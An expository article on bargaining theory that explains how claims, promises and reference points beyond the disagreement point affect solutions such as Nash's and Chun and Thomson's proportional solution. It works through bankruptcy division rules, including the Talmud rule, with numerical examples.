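# Bargaining with claims and reference points other than the disagreement outcome

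## Why is the disagreement point not enough to describe a bargain?

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how parties share the gains from an agreement that each can refuse. Typical examples are an employer and a union settling a wage, or two states settling terms of trade. The standard theory describes every such case only by what the parties could achieve together and what each gets if the talks fail.

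Real negotiators often appeal to something other than the disagreement point, such as a salary someone promised them, a contract signed in better times, or the share they have always taken, even where no court would back them. Economists have built models that add such claims and expectations to the standard description, but they disagree about whether the additions are needed. Understanding this dispute requires knowing the standard model first.

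### The standard model

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) models bargaining between two people, assuming that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. Each person's payoffs (or utilities) are numbers that measure how much that person wants each outcome, and the payoff from a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their payoffs. The zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

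Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes how a researcher models a real negotiation. The researcher lists every possible agreement, works out what would follow from having none, and estimates each party's payoff in every case. The *feasible set*, S, contains all the payoff combinations the parties could reach by agreement. The *disagreement point*, d, lists their payoffs if they reach no agreement. Reaching a point in S takes everyone's consent, but any one party can bring about d by walking away. Theorists usually assume that S is convex (the parties can agree to toss a coin between two agreements), that nobody can get an infinite payoff, and that some agreement makes everyone better off than d.

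A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one point of S for every such problem. Some theorists read a solution as a prediction of what the parties will do, and others read it as advice to an arbitrator. Most of the literature focuses on three solutions.

The Nash solution picks the point x, no worse than disagreement for either party, that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

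maximise (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

The product looks arbitrary, but Nash did not start from it. He started from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet:

- The parties leave no joint gain unused.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, they get the same.
- Changing the scale on which one party's payoffs are measured does not change the actual agreement.
- If some options disappear but the agreed one remains, the parties stick with it.

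Only the product rule meets all four. We can prove this by rescaling the payoffs so that d is (0,0) and the point with the largest product is (1,1). Then no point of S can have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because a mixture of that point with (1,1) would have a product above 1. So S fits inside a larger, symmetric region whose edge is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. In that region, the first two conditions imply that the answer is (1,1), and the last condition implies that this is also the answer for S.

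That last condition drew the most criticism. An option that nobody chooses may still matter, since it shows how much a party could have hoped for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, offered a different set of axioms and a different solution. It uses the *ideal point*, a, which lists the most each party could get if the other received only its disagreement payoff. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as S allows:

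(x₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

On a graph, this is the last feasible point on the straight line from d to a. A monotonicity condition replaces the criticised one. Under it, a party should not end up with less if S grows while the other party's ideal payoff stays the same.

The egalitarian solution, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, takes the largest gain that both parties can have equally:

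x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂

Under this rule, nobody loses when S grows. But the rule compares one party's payoffs directly with another's, so doubling the units of one party's scale changes the agreement.

Kıbrıs shows that the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions can give different results in a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The candidate wants a high tariff, the Union wants a low one, and both get zero if they fail to agree. If the candidate's payoff is t and the Union's is 1 − t, all three solutions set t at one half. If the candidate is instead risk averse, with payoff √t, the Nash tariff falls to a third and the other two solutions give 0.38. If the Union's payoffs in the first case are doubled, only the egalitarian tariff changes, rising to two thirds.

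The choice among the three solutions matters much less when the parties are simply dividing money. Suppose two parties divide 100 and value money at its face amount. With disagreement payoffs of (0,0), the Nash solution maximises x(100 − x), where x is the first party's share, and each gets 50. If the first party instead has a fallback worth 30, d is (30,0) and the solution maximises (x − 30)(100 − x), which gives the first party 65 and the second 35. Each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half of the remaining 70. The ideal point is (100,70), so each could gain at most 70 over its disagreement payoff, and the other two solutions also give 65 and 35.

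The first party's fallback of 30 raised its payoff from the agreement by 15. This is also why a party may want to choose its disagreement payoffs strategically, as threats. In this example, the two parties differ only in their fallbacks.

### Two firms with one budget

Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, designed a laboratory case that challenges this view. A firm has a salary budget of 2,490 points for two department heads, and its policy is to pay the better performer 1,660 and the other 830. Then business turns bad and the budget drops to 2,050. The firm leaves the two heads to divide this amount, and if they fail to agree, both lose their jobs and earn nothing.

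If we treat the old policy as a promise, we can compare the firm with a second one that has made no promises. The second firm also has 2,050 points to divide between two heads, who also get nothing if they fail to agree. If payoffs are measured in points of salary, both firms have the same feasible set (any two salaries adding up to at most 2,050) and the same disagreement point, (0,0). All three solutions therefore give each head 1,025 in both firms.

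Choosing a different bargaining solution won't help, because a solution depends only on S and d and so must give the same answer whenever those two are the same. Theorists call this feature *welfarism*, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to it. Using the ideal point doesn't solve the problem either, because it is calculated from S and d. A weighted Nash solution, in which one party's gain counts for more, also fails. Weights of two thirds and one third would reproduce the old ratio of salaries, but they would do so in both firms, unless the modeller chose the weights after looking at the promise.

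Compared with the old salaries, the equal answer leaves the head who had been promised 1,660 with 635 points less and the head who had been promised 830 with 195 more, in a year when the firm is cutting pay. Many people would find the equal answer odd in the first firm but fine in the second. Actual pay cuts also tend to start from existing pay. Gächter and Riedl give the example of United Airlines, which negotiated temporary wage cuts with its unions under threat of bankruptcy in 2002 and 2003. The cuts ranged from 29 percent for the highly paid pilots to 9 percent for flight attendants. Those are percentages of an earlier wage, which neither S nor d contains.

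Roemer (1990), in *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory*, restated Nash's axioms for rules that depend on the physical situation (who could get which goods) rather than only on the resulting payoffs. The axioms then hardly restrict the outcome. For any finite number of situations, and any choice of an efficient outcome in each, some rule satisfies all the axioms and delivers exactly those outcomes, so long as the choices do not directly contradict an axiom. Much of the force of Nash's theorem therefore comes from welfarism, the decision to ignore everything except payoffs. Anyone who gives up welfarism to take the promise into account has to supply new principles, or the theory will permit nearly any outcome.

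### Does a promise matter only through payoffs?

Defenders of the standard model have a good reply, based on Nash. He treated two prospects as equivalent if each party was indifferent between them, which made the graph of payoffs "a complete representation of the essential features of the situation". On this view, a promise can matter only by changing the payoffs. If the better-paid head could sue for her 1,660, her disagreement payoff is higher than zero. If colleagues would shun anyone who took advantage of the cut, some agreements are worth less than the salaries alone. If she would resent getting 1,025, her payoff from it is lower. In each case the two firms differ in S or d, so the model can treat them differently. If the promise changes no payoff, the defender says, it is no longer relevant.

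This seems right for promises that a court would enforce, but resentment is a harder case. Suppose the better-paid head loses half a point of payoff for every point by which her salary falls short of 1,660, while her colleague cares only about his own salary. Up to 1,660, a salary of x gives her x − ½(1,660 − x), which is 1.5x − 830. If the talks fail, she gets no salary and resents that too, so her disagreement payoff is −830 and her gain from an agreement is 1.5x. The promise has changed her payoffs a good deal, yet the Nash solution still gives her 1,025. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her about 991. The egalitarian solution gives her only 820, because each point of salary now adds 1.5 to her payoff and she needs fewer points to match her colleague's gain.

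If she instead resents a bad deal but not a breakdown, with everything else unchanged, her disagreement payoff goes back to zero and the Nash solution gives her about 1,302. Whether the promise helps its holder therefore depends on how she would feel if there were no deal, which is a strange thing for it to depend on and hard to measure. The modeller also had to know the figure 1,660 before writing down any of these payoffs. The reply keeps the promise out of the bargaining solution by moving it into the measurement of payoffs, where somebody still has to decide what effect it has.

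A promise might also matter without changing payoffs. Suppose that in the last seconds before a deadline each head names a demand, and each gets it only if the two demands fit within the budget. A head who expects the other to demand 1,300 does best by demanding 750, and one who expects 1,025 does best by demanding 1,025. As Gächter and Riedl observe, every efficient division is an equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its demand alone. The parties therefore need some way to form expectations about which equilibrium will occur, and a promise they both remember could provide it.

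Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, distinguish *hard leverage*, which is a binding commitment, from *soft leverage*, which is an appeal to a focal point. A focal point is an outcome that stands out so that each side expects the other to settle on it. A promise that no one can enforce gives at most soft leverage.

Two results support the defender's view that payoffs are enough to describe a bargain. Nash showed in 1953 that the demand game leads to his solution if incompatible demands are sometimes granted anyway and the probability of this shrinks towards zero. Ariel Rubinstein's game of alternating offers has a single equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. So payoffs alone can determine the outcome when the procedure is specified tightly enough. Most negotiation follows a looser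 procedure, and there the defender's claim that a bare promise no longer matters looks weakest.

### Claims, entitlements and reference points

Several terms can describe what the better-paid head has in the first firm, and they differ in meaning. A *claim* is the amount that a party asks for on some ground, here the 1,660. An *entitlement* is a claim that its holder is disposed to defend. An opening demand that a negotiator makes for effect and drops at the first refusal is therefore a claim but not an entitlement. Gächter and Riedl take the idea of entitlement from the economist Ekkehart Schlicht, who pairs it with *obligation*, another person's claim that someone accepts and is disposed to respect. An entitlement is *recognised* when the other parties accept it in this way. Legal rights are distinct from both claims and entitlements. Gantner and Oexl (2023) also distinguish "legal" property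 rights, which come from the power to decide, from "moral" ones, which are rights as the individual perceives them.

A *reference point* is any outcome, feasible or not, from which someone measures gains, losses or shares. The disagreement point is one example. The old pair of salaries is another if the two heads measure their losses from it, even if neither thinks it entitles them to anything.

Models with a second reference point differ mainly in where that point lies. Albizuri, Dietzenbacher and Zarzuelo (2019), in *Bargaining with Independence of Higher or Irrelevant Claims*, sort them by whether it is inside the feasible set. Gupta and Livne (1988) placed it inside, as a floor set by what the parties did before the negotiation. Chun and Thomson (1992), in *Bargaining problems with claims*, placed it outside, as a list of earlier commitments that the parties can no longer honour in full.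 A reference point based on contracts or past use can lie either inside or outside the set.

| Point | Is it feasible? | Where does it come from? | In the firm with 2,050 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims point | No, the claims cannot all be met together | Earlier commitments, rights, needs or demands | (1,660, 830) |
| Reference outcome | Yes, and better for all than disagreement | Dealings before the negotiation, which the parties accept as a floor | Interim pay of, say, (1,000, 500) |
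| Ideal point | Normally not | Calculation from S and d | (2,050, 2,050) |
| Contract | Sometimes, and it may stop being so when conditions change | Terms that the parties agreed earlier | Written salary terms, if there are any |
| Past use | Sometimes | Custom or the status quo | Last year's salaries |

Unlike the other rows, contracts and past use also do not start out as payoffs. A contract lists prices and duties, and past use is measured in hours, acres or litres. Someone has to work out what these are worth to each party before they can be plotted with S and d, and the parties may well disagree about that value before they begin to divide anything.

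## How is a sum divided when the claims on it add up to more?

The two department heads in the first firm claim 1,660 and 830 points from a budget of 2,050, which is 440 less than their combined claims. The creditors of a bankrupt company are in the same position. Economists call this a *claims problem*, or bankruptcy problem. Several parties must divide a fixed sum E, the estate, and their claims c₁, c₂, …, cₙ add up to a total C larger than E.

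The basic model assumes that the claims are true. It also treats the estate as money, so whatever one party gives up, another can have in full. A *rule* picks a list of awards for every claims problem. The awards must add up to E, and each party must get between zero and its full claim. The upper limit excludes the equal split of 1,025 points each that the standard solutions recommended, because the lower-paid head claims only 830.

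The formal study of these problems began with *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1980; journal version 1982). *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the large literature that followed and defines about ten rules, four of which get most of the attention.

### Four rules

The *proportional rule* pays everyone the same fraction of their claim:

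xᵢ = (E / C) × cᵢ

It treats every dollar of debt alike, no matter who holds it, and modern bankruptcy law often uses it.

The *constrained equal awards* rule pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim:

xᵢ = min(cᵢ, λ)

Here λ is the number that makes the awards add up to E. The same awards result from paying out the estate a little at a time, in equal amounts to each party. Once the party with the smallest claim is paid in full, it drops out and the others continue to receive equal amounts. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, adopted this rule for bankruptcies.

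The *constrained equal losses* rule makes everyone fall short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody goes below zero:

xᵢ = max(cᵢ − λ, 0)

This time we start from full payment and take equal amounts away from everyone until the awards add up to the estate. Anyone whose award reaches zero loses nothing more.

The *Talmud rule* combines equal awards with equal losses and switches between them at the halfway point:

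xᵢ = min(½cᵢ, λ) if E ≤ ½C

xᵢ = cᵢ − min(½cᵢ, λ) if E ≥ ½C

If the estate covers less than half of the total claims, the parties share it equally, except that nobody gets more than half of their claim. If it covers more than half, they share the losses equally, except that nobody loses more than half of their claim.

Suppose three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate of 200. The proportional rule pays a third of each claim, so they get 33.3, 66.7 and 100. The equal awards rule gives each creditor 66.7, since nobody claims less than that. The equal losses rule splits the shortfall of 400 equally, but each share would be 133.3, which is more than the smallest creditor's whole claim. She therefore gets nothing, and the other two lose 150 each and get 50 and 150. Under the Talmud rule, all three receive equal amounts until the smallest creditor has 50, half of her claim. That uses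 up 150, and the other two split the remaining 50, so the awards are 50, 75 and 75.

| Estate | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7, 33.3, 50 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0, 0, 100 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| 200 | 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 0, 50, 150 | 50, 75, 75 |
| 300 | 50, 100, 150 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 200 | 50, 100, 150 |
| 400 | 66.7, 133.3, 200 | 100, 150, 150 | 33.3, 133.3, 233.3 | 50, 125, 225 |

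Agreeing that claims should count therefore leaves much of the division undecided. With 200 to divide, the smallest creditor could get two thirds of her claim or nothing, depending on the rule. In the firm, the better-paid head would get 1,367 points under the proportional rule, 1,220 under equal awards, and 1,440 under either equal losses or the Talmud rule.

Part of the disagreement is about reference points. The equal awards rule measures everyone's position from zero, which is what the heads have if their talks fail, while the equal losses rule measures it from the claims.

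### The contested garment

For estates of 100, 200 and 300, the divisions in the last column of the table come from the Talmud, a 2,000-year-old text that forms the basis of Jewish law. They concern a man who died owing money to three women. Commentators struggled with the numbers for centuries. Dividing 100 equally makes sense, and the division of 300 looks proportional, but dividing 200 into 50, 75 and 75 fits neither pattern. One scholar suggested that a copyist had made mistakes.

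Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found a single rule behind all three cases. They explained it through another passage, in which two people hold a garment. The judges award three quarters to the one who claims all of it and one quarter to the one who claims half. The person who claims half concedes the other half, so they dispute only one half, which they split equally.

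For any two claimants, each first receives what the other concedes, and they then split the rest:

x₁ = (E − c₂)₊ + ½[E − (E − c₁)₊ − (E − c₂)₊]

The plus sign means that a negative number counts as zero. In the firm, the better-paid head concedes 390 points (2,050 minus her claim of 1,660) and her colleague concedes 1,220. Each gets what the other concedes plus half of the contested 440, so she gets 1,440 and he gets 610.

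To extend this to more claimants, Aumann and Maschler looked for divisions that every pair would accept under the garment rule. With awards of 50, 75 and 75, the smallest and middle creditors have 125 between them. The smallest claims 100 and concedes 25, while the middle one claims 200 and concedes nothing. Splitting the contested 100 equally gives them 50 and 75, which is what they already have. The same calculation works for the other two pairs. It does not work for the proportional awards, which give the smallest and middle creditors 100 between them. Each would claim all of it, so the garment rule would give them 50 each instead of 33.3 and 66.7.

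Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one division that passes this test for all pairs, and that the Talmud rule produces it. To see why there is only one, suppose two different divisions of the same estate passed. Then some claimant would get more in the second than in the first, and another would get less. One of the divisions must give this pair at least as much in total as the other does, yet it gives one of them less. This can't happen, because under the garment rule neither claimant gets less unless there is less to share.

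They found the answer by a different route. For each group of creditors, they calculated what it could get without going to court, which is whatever remains after everyone else has been paid in full. They then computed the *nucleolus*, a solution from game theory that makes the largest complaint of any group as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It matched the Talmud's numbers exactly. They looked only afterwards for a rationale that ancient rabbis could have known.

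The three cases alone can't show that the rabbis had this rule in mind, because none of the estates exceeds half of the total debt. The scholar Piniles proposed a rule in 1861 that agrees with the Talmud rule up to that point, so it also fits all three cases. The garment case counts against his rule, which would divide the garment into five eighths and three eighths. But some authorities held that the garment passage has no bearing on bankruptcy, because the claims to the garment conflict and at least one must be false, whereas all three debts are valid. Aumann and Maschler replied that it isn't clear why this difference should stop anyone from splitting the contested amount equally.

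### What separates the rules

Theorists compare rules by their properties, much as Nash compared bargaining solutions. The four rules share some basic properties. For example, a party with a larger claim never gets a smaller award or bears a smaller loss than a party with a smaller claim.

A rule is *consistent* if any group of claimants who pool their awards and divide them again by the same rule get the same awards. This means that once some creditors have taken their money and left, the others have no reason to reopen the settlement. All four rules are consistent, but O'Neill's random arrival rule, which also looks sensible, is not. Under it, creditors arrive in a random order and each takes her full claim until the money runs out. Each creditor's award is the average of what she gets over all possible orders. For our estate of 200, the awards are 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3. If the smallest and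 middle creditors pool their 116.7 and apply the rule again, they get 50 and 66.7, so the smallest creditor has a reason to ask for a second division.

A rule is *self-dual* if it gives the same awards whether it is used to divide the money or the shortfall. The proportional and Talmud rules are self-dual. Equal awards and equal losses are not, since dividing the shortfall by one gives the same awards as dividing the money by the other. Maimonides seems to have thought that it matters which is being divided. When all the bidders at an auction back out and the seller suffers a loss, Maimonides divides the loss equally, with nobody paying more than their bid. So he equalised whatever was changing hands, whether money was coming in or going out. But as Aumann and Maschler point out, a creditor who recovers part of a loan receives a cheque and is still worse off than before she lent the money.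 She could reasonably see this as a gain or as a loss, and a self-dual rule gives her the same award either way.

Two further properties concern changes in the size of the estate. Under *composition down*, if the estate turns out to be smaller than expected, the parties can divide it using either their original claims or the awards they were expecting, and the result is the same. Under *composition up*, if the estate turns out to be larger, they can divide the whole estate again or keep their awards and divide the extra money according to what remains of their claims, again with the same result. The proportional, equal awards and equal losses rules satisfy both properties.

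The Talmud rule satisfies neither. Suppose a court announces an estate of 300, promises the creditors 50, 100 and 150, and then discovers that there is only 200. Dividing the 200 according to the original debts gives 50, 75 and 75. Treating the promises as the claims gives 25, 62.5 and 112.5, so the largest creditor gains and the other two lose. This is a serious weakness wherever one settlement supplies the claims for the next dispute, as the old salaries did in the firm.

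The last property, *claims truncation*, requires that the awards stay the same when any claim larger than the estate is reduced to the size of the estate. If there is only 200 to divide, a claim of 300 counts as 200. Equal awards and the Talmud rule satisfy this. Truncation would change the awards from 33.3, 66.7 and 100 to 40, 80 and 80 under the proportional rule, and from 0, 50 and 150 to 0, 100 and 100 under equal losses.

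The argument for truncation is that nobody can receive more than there is, so any part of a claim above that amount is irrelevant. This is convincing for the garment, because nobody can own more than all of it, but less so for debts. A creditor can lend 300 to someone who ends up with 200, and truncation then ignores a third of what she lent.

| Rule | Consistent | Self-dual | Composition, up and down | Truncation |
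|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal awards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal losses | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Talmud | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No other rule could have every property in the table. The proof uses the fact, from Thomson's survey, that truncation has a mirror image, in which each party first receives whatever the others concede and the rule is then applied to what remains of the claims and the estate. A self-dual rule that satisfies truncation must also satisfy this mirror image. With two parties, once each has received what the other concedes, both claim at least everything that is left, so truncation reduces each claim to that amount. The shortfall then equals the sum left to divide, and a self-dual rule must give each party half of it. This is the garment rule. Consistency extends it to the Talmud rule for larger groups, and the Talmud rule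 fails composition.

So anyone choosing a rule has to give something up. If the parties expect to revise their settlement several times, composition seems hard to do without, which favours the proportional rule over the Talmud rule. In a one-off ownership dispute, truncation seems more important.

### Floors and past shortfalls

The proportional rule can leave a party with a small claim with very little, while under equal awards the differences between large claims can have little effect. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a family of rules between these two. Everyone first receives a fixed floor, or their full claim if it is smaller. The rest of the estate then goes to the parties in proportion to the unpaid part of their claims. With a floor of 50, our three creditors get 55.6, 66.7 and 77.8. A floor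 of zero gives the proportional rule, and a floor of 66.7 gives equal awards. The English Premier League shares its broadcasting revenue in a similar way, with an equal share for each club and additional payments for performance.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that, for a given L, only this rule meets two conditions: nobody gets less than the floor unless they claim less, and parties with claims above the floor can't increase their joint award by shifting claims among themselves. The theorem doesn't determine how high the floor should be, which is presumably what the parties would argue about.

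They also state that the rules satisfy composition up, but one of their own examples contradicts this. With claims of 50 and 100, an estate of 100 and a floor of 25, the awards are 37.5 and 62.5. If the same 100 arrives in two instalments of 50, each instalment exactly covers the floor for both parties, so each party ends up with 50. A group that uses such a rule year after year therefore has to decide whether the floor applies to each payment or to the total.

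Repeated division raises another problem, since a party that did badly last year may want compensation this year. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Historical claims problems*, start from any ordinary rule R and build the past into it:

xᵢ = min(cᵢ, Rᵢ(c̃, E) + λ)

Here c̃ is the list of present claims with all past shortfalls added. The rule R divides the estate according to these larger claims. Nobody may get more than their present claim, so the parties return any excess, and those still short receive equal top-ups of λ.

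In one example, three parties claim 10, 5 and 2 from an estate of 15, and their past shortfalls are 5, 5 and 18. Adding the shortfalls to the claims gives adjusted claims of 15, 10 and 20. The equal-losses rule subtracts 10 from each, which leaves awards of 5, 0 and 10. The third party can keep only the 2 it originally claimed, so the other two split the remaining 8 equally, and the final awards are 9, 4 and 2. If the past shortfalls were ignored, the same rule would give about 9.3, 4.3 and 1.3.

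The method keeps some properties of the original rule. Equal parties with equal histories still get the same amount, and nobody loses when the estate grows. But the method does not always preserve consistency, self-duality or composition. A party can even get less after its present claim goes up, although the example that Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues give uses an artificial rule that changes the order of priority when claims change. In their example of inconsistency, the difference is only about 0.01 on an award of 2.2.

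A bigger worry is that the method counts an old shortfall at full value, however long ago it happened, and treats every past claim as valid. Parties with a long history are likely to disagree about both assumptions.

### Claims problems as bargaining problems

We can also treat a claims problem as a bargaining problem and apply the classical solutions to it, as Nir Dagan and Oscar Volij did in 1993. The disagreement point is zero for everyone. The feasible set contains every list of awards that adds up to at most E and gives nobody more than their claim.

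The Nash solution then produces the equal awards rule. Moving money from a larger award to a smaller one raises the product of the gains, so the product is highest when the awards are equal, except for creditors whose smaller claims are paid in full. The egalitarian solution also gives each of our creditors 66.7. But if the estate is 400, it stops at 100 each, because the creditor with the smallest claim is then fully paid, and it leaves 100 undivided. Splitting that 100 equally between the other two gives equal awards again.

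The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of their ideal payoff. Nobody can get more than the estate, so the ideal payoffs here are 100, 200 and 200, and the awards are 40, 80 and 80. This is the proportional rule applied to truncated claims.

Neither the ordinary proportional rule nor the equal losses rule can arise in this way. Truncating each claim at the estate doesn't change the feasible set, since no award could exceed the estate anyway. Every bargaining solution must then give the same awards before and after truncation, but these two rules don't. A weighted Nash solution does produce the proportional rule if we use the claims as weights, but this has the same problem as weighting the two salaries.

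Even the feasible set reflects a choice by the modeller. In the firm, the lower-paid head could physically get 1,025 points. The Nash solution gives him 830 only because the modeller has ruled out anything above his claim.

Another option is to derive the disagreement point from the claims. Aumann and Maschler note that if each of two parties starts from what the other concedes, most of the well-known bargaining solutions give the garment division. In the firm, the starting point would be 1,220 points for the better-paid head and 390 for her colleague. But both would get zero if they failed to agree, so this point describes their claims rather than the outcome of disagreement.

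## How does a claims point change the solution of a bargaining problem?

When creditors divide an estate, each dollar one gives up is available to another. Most bargains don't involve such an even exchange. Shorter hours, for example, may matter little to an employer and a great deal to the workers, so a concession can be worth several times as much to the side that receives it as to the side that makes it. To handle claims in such cases, we have to add them to the full bargaining problem.

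Chun and Thomson added a *claims point* c to the standard bargaining problem, which consists of a feasible set S and a disagreement point d. The claims point lists the payoff each party claims. Each party claims at least its disagreement payoff, and c lies outside S, so the parties cannot satisfy all the claims together. In Chun and Thomson's version, nobody claims more than their ideal payoff.

The claims may just be expectations that the parties bring to the negotiation. But Gerber (2005), in *Reference functions and solutions to bargaining problems with and without claims*, adds the assumption that the claims are credible or verifiable and that all the parties agree a fair solution should take them into account. This assumption leaves out many real negotiations, in which the parties argue about the claims themselves.

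### The proportional solution

Chun and Thomson's *proportional solution* is the last feasible point on the straight line from d to c:

x = d + t(c − d), with the largest t that keeps x in S

Every party gets its disagreement payoff plus the same fraction t of the amount by which its claim exceeds that payoff. If the parties are dividing money and their disagreement payoffs d are zero, this is the proportional rule for creditors.

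Albizuri and colleagues use an example in which the frontier of S consists of straight lines joining (0,2), (4,1) and (6,0). Party 1 gains four units for every unit party 2 gives up between (0,2) and (4,1), and two units after that. The disagreement point is (0,0), and the claims are 2 for party 1 and 4 for party 2. The proportional solution gives each party the same fraction t of its claim, so it has the form (2t, 4t). Substituting this into the equation for the upper part of the frontier, x₁ + 4x₂ = 8, gives 18t = 8, so t is 4/9 and the solution is about (0.89, 1.78).

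Party 2 claims 4 here, although it could never get more than 2. Chun and Thomson's version rules out such a claim, but Albizuri and colleagues allow it.

### Why four conditions leave only one solution

Chun and Thomson supported their solution with a theorem. It extends three of Nash's conditions to problems with claims and adds monotonicity:

- **Efficiency.** No feasible outcome would make everyone better off.
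- **Symmetry.** If S looks the same from both sides and the parties have equal claims and equal disagreement payoffs, they get the same.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the scale of one party's payoffs, in S, d and c alike, does not change the actual agreement.
- **Monotonicity.** If S grows while d and c stay the same, nobody gets less.

Only the proportional solution meets all four. Albizuri and colleagues give a short proof for a slightly different class of problems, and we can follow it in their example.

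First, we double the numbers on party 1's scale. The claims become (4,4), the corners of the frontier become (0,2), (8,1) and (12,0), and the proportional point becomes (1.78, 1.78). Under scale invariance, solving this problem also solves the original one.

The next step removes everything from S except the square with its top corner at (1.78, 1.78). (The actual proof makes the square's sides bulge slightly to avoid flat edges.) The parties are now interchangeable and have equal claims, so symmetry gives them equal payoffs, and efficiency puts those payoffs at the corner.

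By monotonicity, restoring the rest of S cannot leave either party with less than 1.78. The frontier slopes downwards at this point, so no other outcome in S gives both parties at least that much, and the solution stays there. Halving party 1's numbers again gives (0.89, 1.78).

The theorem fails if we drop any of its conditions. Without efficiency, the remaining conditions would allow a rule that always picks the disagreement point. Without symmetry, they would allow a rule that gives one party as much of its claim as possible before the other gets anything. Scale invariance and monotonicity each exclude a more serious alternative, discussed below.

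What I find most striking about the theorem is that it has no counterpart in the standard model.

Without claims, no bargaining solution is efficient, symmetric, monotonic and independent of the units of payoff. Only the egalitarian solution meets the first three conditions, and it changes with the units. A claims point solves this problem because each party's claim provides a unit for measuring that party's payoff. We can then compare the fractions of their claims that two parties receive, whatever scales we use for their payoffs.

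The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the ideal point in a similar way, but the ideal point can move when S grows, and a party may then lose. The claims point is assumed to stay fixed, which is a safe assumption for debts, since they don't grow when the debtor's prospects improve. It is less safe for expectations, since a department head who hears that business is improving may well expect more.

Chun and Thomson also tried two other approaches, one based on changes in the disagreement point d and the claims point c, and the other on changes in the number of parties. To their surprise, both led to the proportional solution again.

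### Equal losses and capped gains

Bossert (1993), in *An Alternative Solution to Bargaining Problems with Claims*, proposed that all parties should fall short of their claims by the same amount. His *claim-egalitarian solution* is

xᵢ = cᵢ − λ

where λ is the smallest loss that makes the outcome feasible. In the example, the point (2 − λ, 4 − λ) reaches the frontier when λ is 2, so the solution is (0,2). Party 1 loses its whole claim and party 2 loses half.

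This solution meets the other three conditions but not scale invariance. If we double party 1's numbers, the claims are equal, and equal losses lead to (1.78, 1.78). In the original units, this is (0.89, 1.78), the proportional outcome. A change of units that doesn't affect party 1's preferences therefore raises its payoff from zero to almost half of its claim. The claim-egalitarian solution makes sense only if we can compare the parties' losses directly, as we can when both count money and value it equally.

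With three parties, equal losses can also push a party below its disagreement payoff. Suppose three people claim 50, 300 and 300 from an estate of 300. The shortfall is 350, so each would lose 116.7, and the person with the smallest claim would have to pay 66.7 into the estate. She would do better to refuse the deal. This can't happen with two parties if neither claims more than its ideal payoff, because party 2 can receive its full claim if party 1 gets only its disagreement payoff.

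Bossert therefore also proposed an extended version, in which no party falls below its disagreement payoff. When the parties are dividing money, this version is the constrained equal losses rule.

Albizuri and colleagues instead use claims only as upper limits. Their *constrained Nash solution* maximises the product of the parties' gains among the feasible outcomes that give nobody more than their claim. Without claims, the Nash solution to the example is (4,1). But party 1 claims only 2, so the constrained solution is (2, 1.5). Party 2's claim of 4 has no effect.

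A fourth proposal, from Herrero (1997), *Endogenous reference points and the adjusted proportional solution for bargaining problems*, changes the starting point to what each party can still get after the others receive their full claims, or to its disagreement payoff if that is higher. In the example, party 2 can still get 1.5 when party 1 gets 2, but party 2's claim of 4 would leave nothing for party 1, so the starting point is (0, 1.5). The line from there to the claims point meets the frontier at about (0.33, 1.92). For the two department heads with 2,050 points to divide, this method gives 1,440 and 610, the same as the contested garment rule.

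| Solution | Payoffs | Share of claim received | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | (0.89, 1.78) | 44% and 44% | 1.11 and 2.22 |
| Claim-egalitarian | (0, 2) | 0% and 50% | 2 and 2 |
| Constrained Nash | (2, 1.5) | 100% and 38% | 0 and 2.5 |
| Adjusted proportional | (0.33, 1.92) | 17% and 48% | 1.67 and 2.08 |

The example is unfavorable to the claim-egalitarian solution. Starting from (0,2), party 2 could give up half a unit and party 1 would receive its entire claim. The constrained Nash solution selects the resulting outcome because it takes into account how much one party must give up to help the other. The proportional solution makes much less use of this trade-off because it fixes the ratio between the two payoffs.

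### Should a higher claim bring a higher payoff?

Albizuri and colleagues argue for two conditions that limit the influence of large claims. Under *independence of higher claims*, if two parties are interchangeable in S, the payoff of the one with the smaller claim does not depend on how much larger the other's claim is. Under *independence of irrelevant claims*, the outcome stays the same if some claims fall but none falls below what its holder was going to get.

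The proportional solution fails both. In the firm with claims of 1,660 and 830, it gives the lower-paid head 683 points. If the firm had promised his colleague 2,000 instead of 1,660, he would get 601, although his own claim and the budget are unchanged. If it had promised her 1,400, which is still more than the 1,367 she gets under the original claims, her salary would drop to 1,287 and his would rise to 763.

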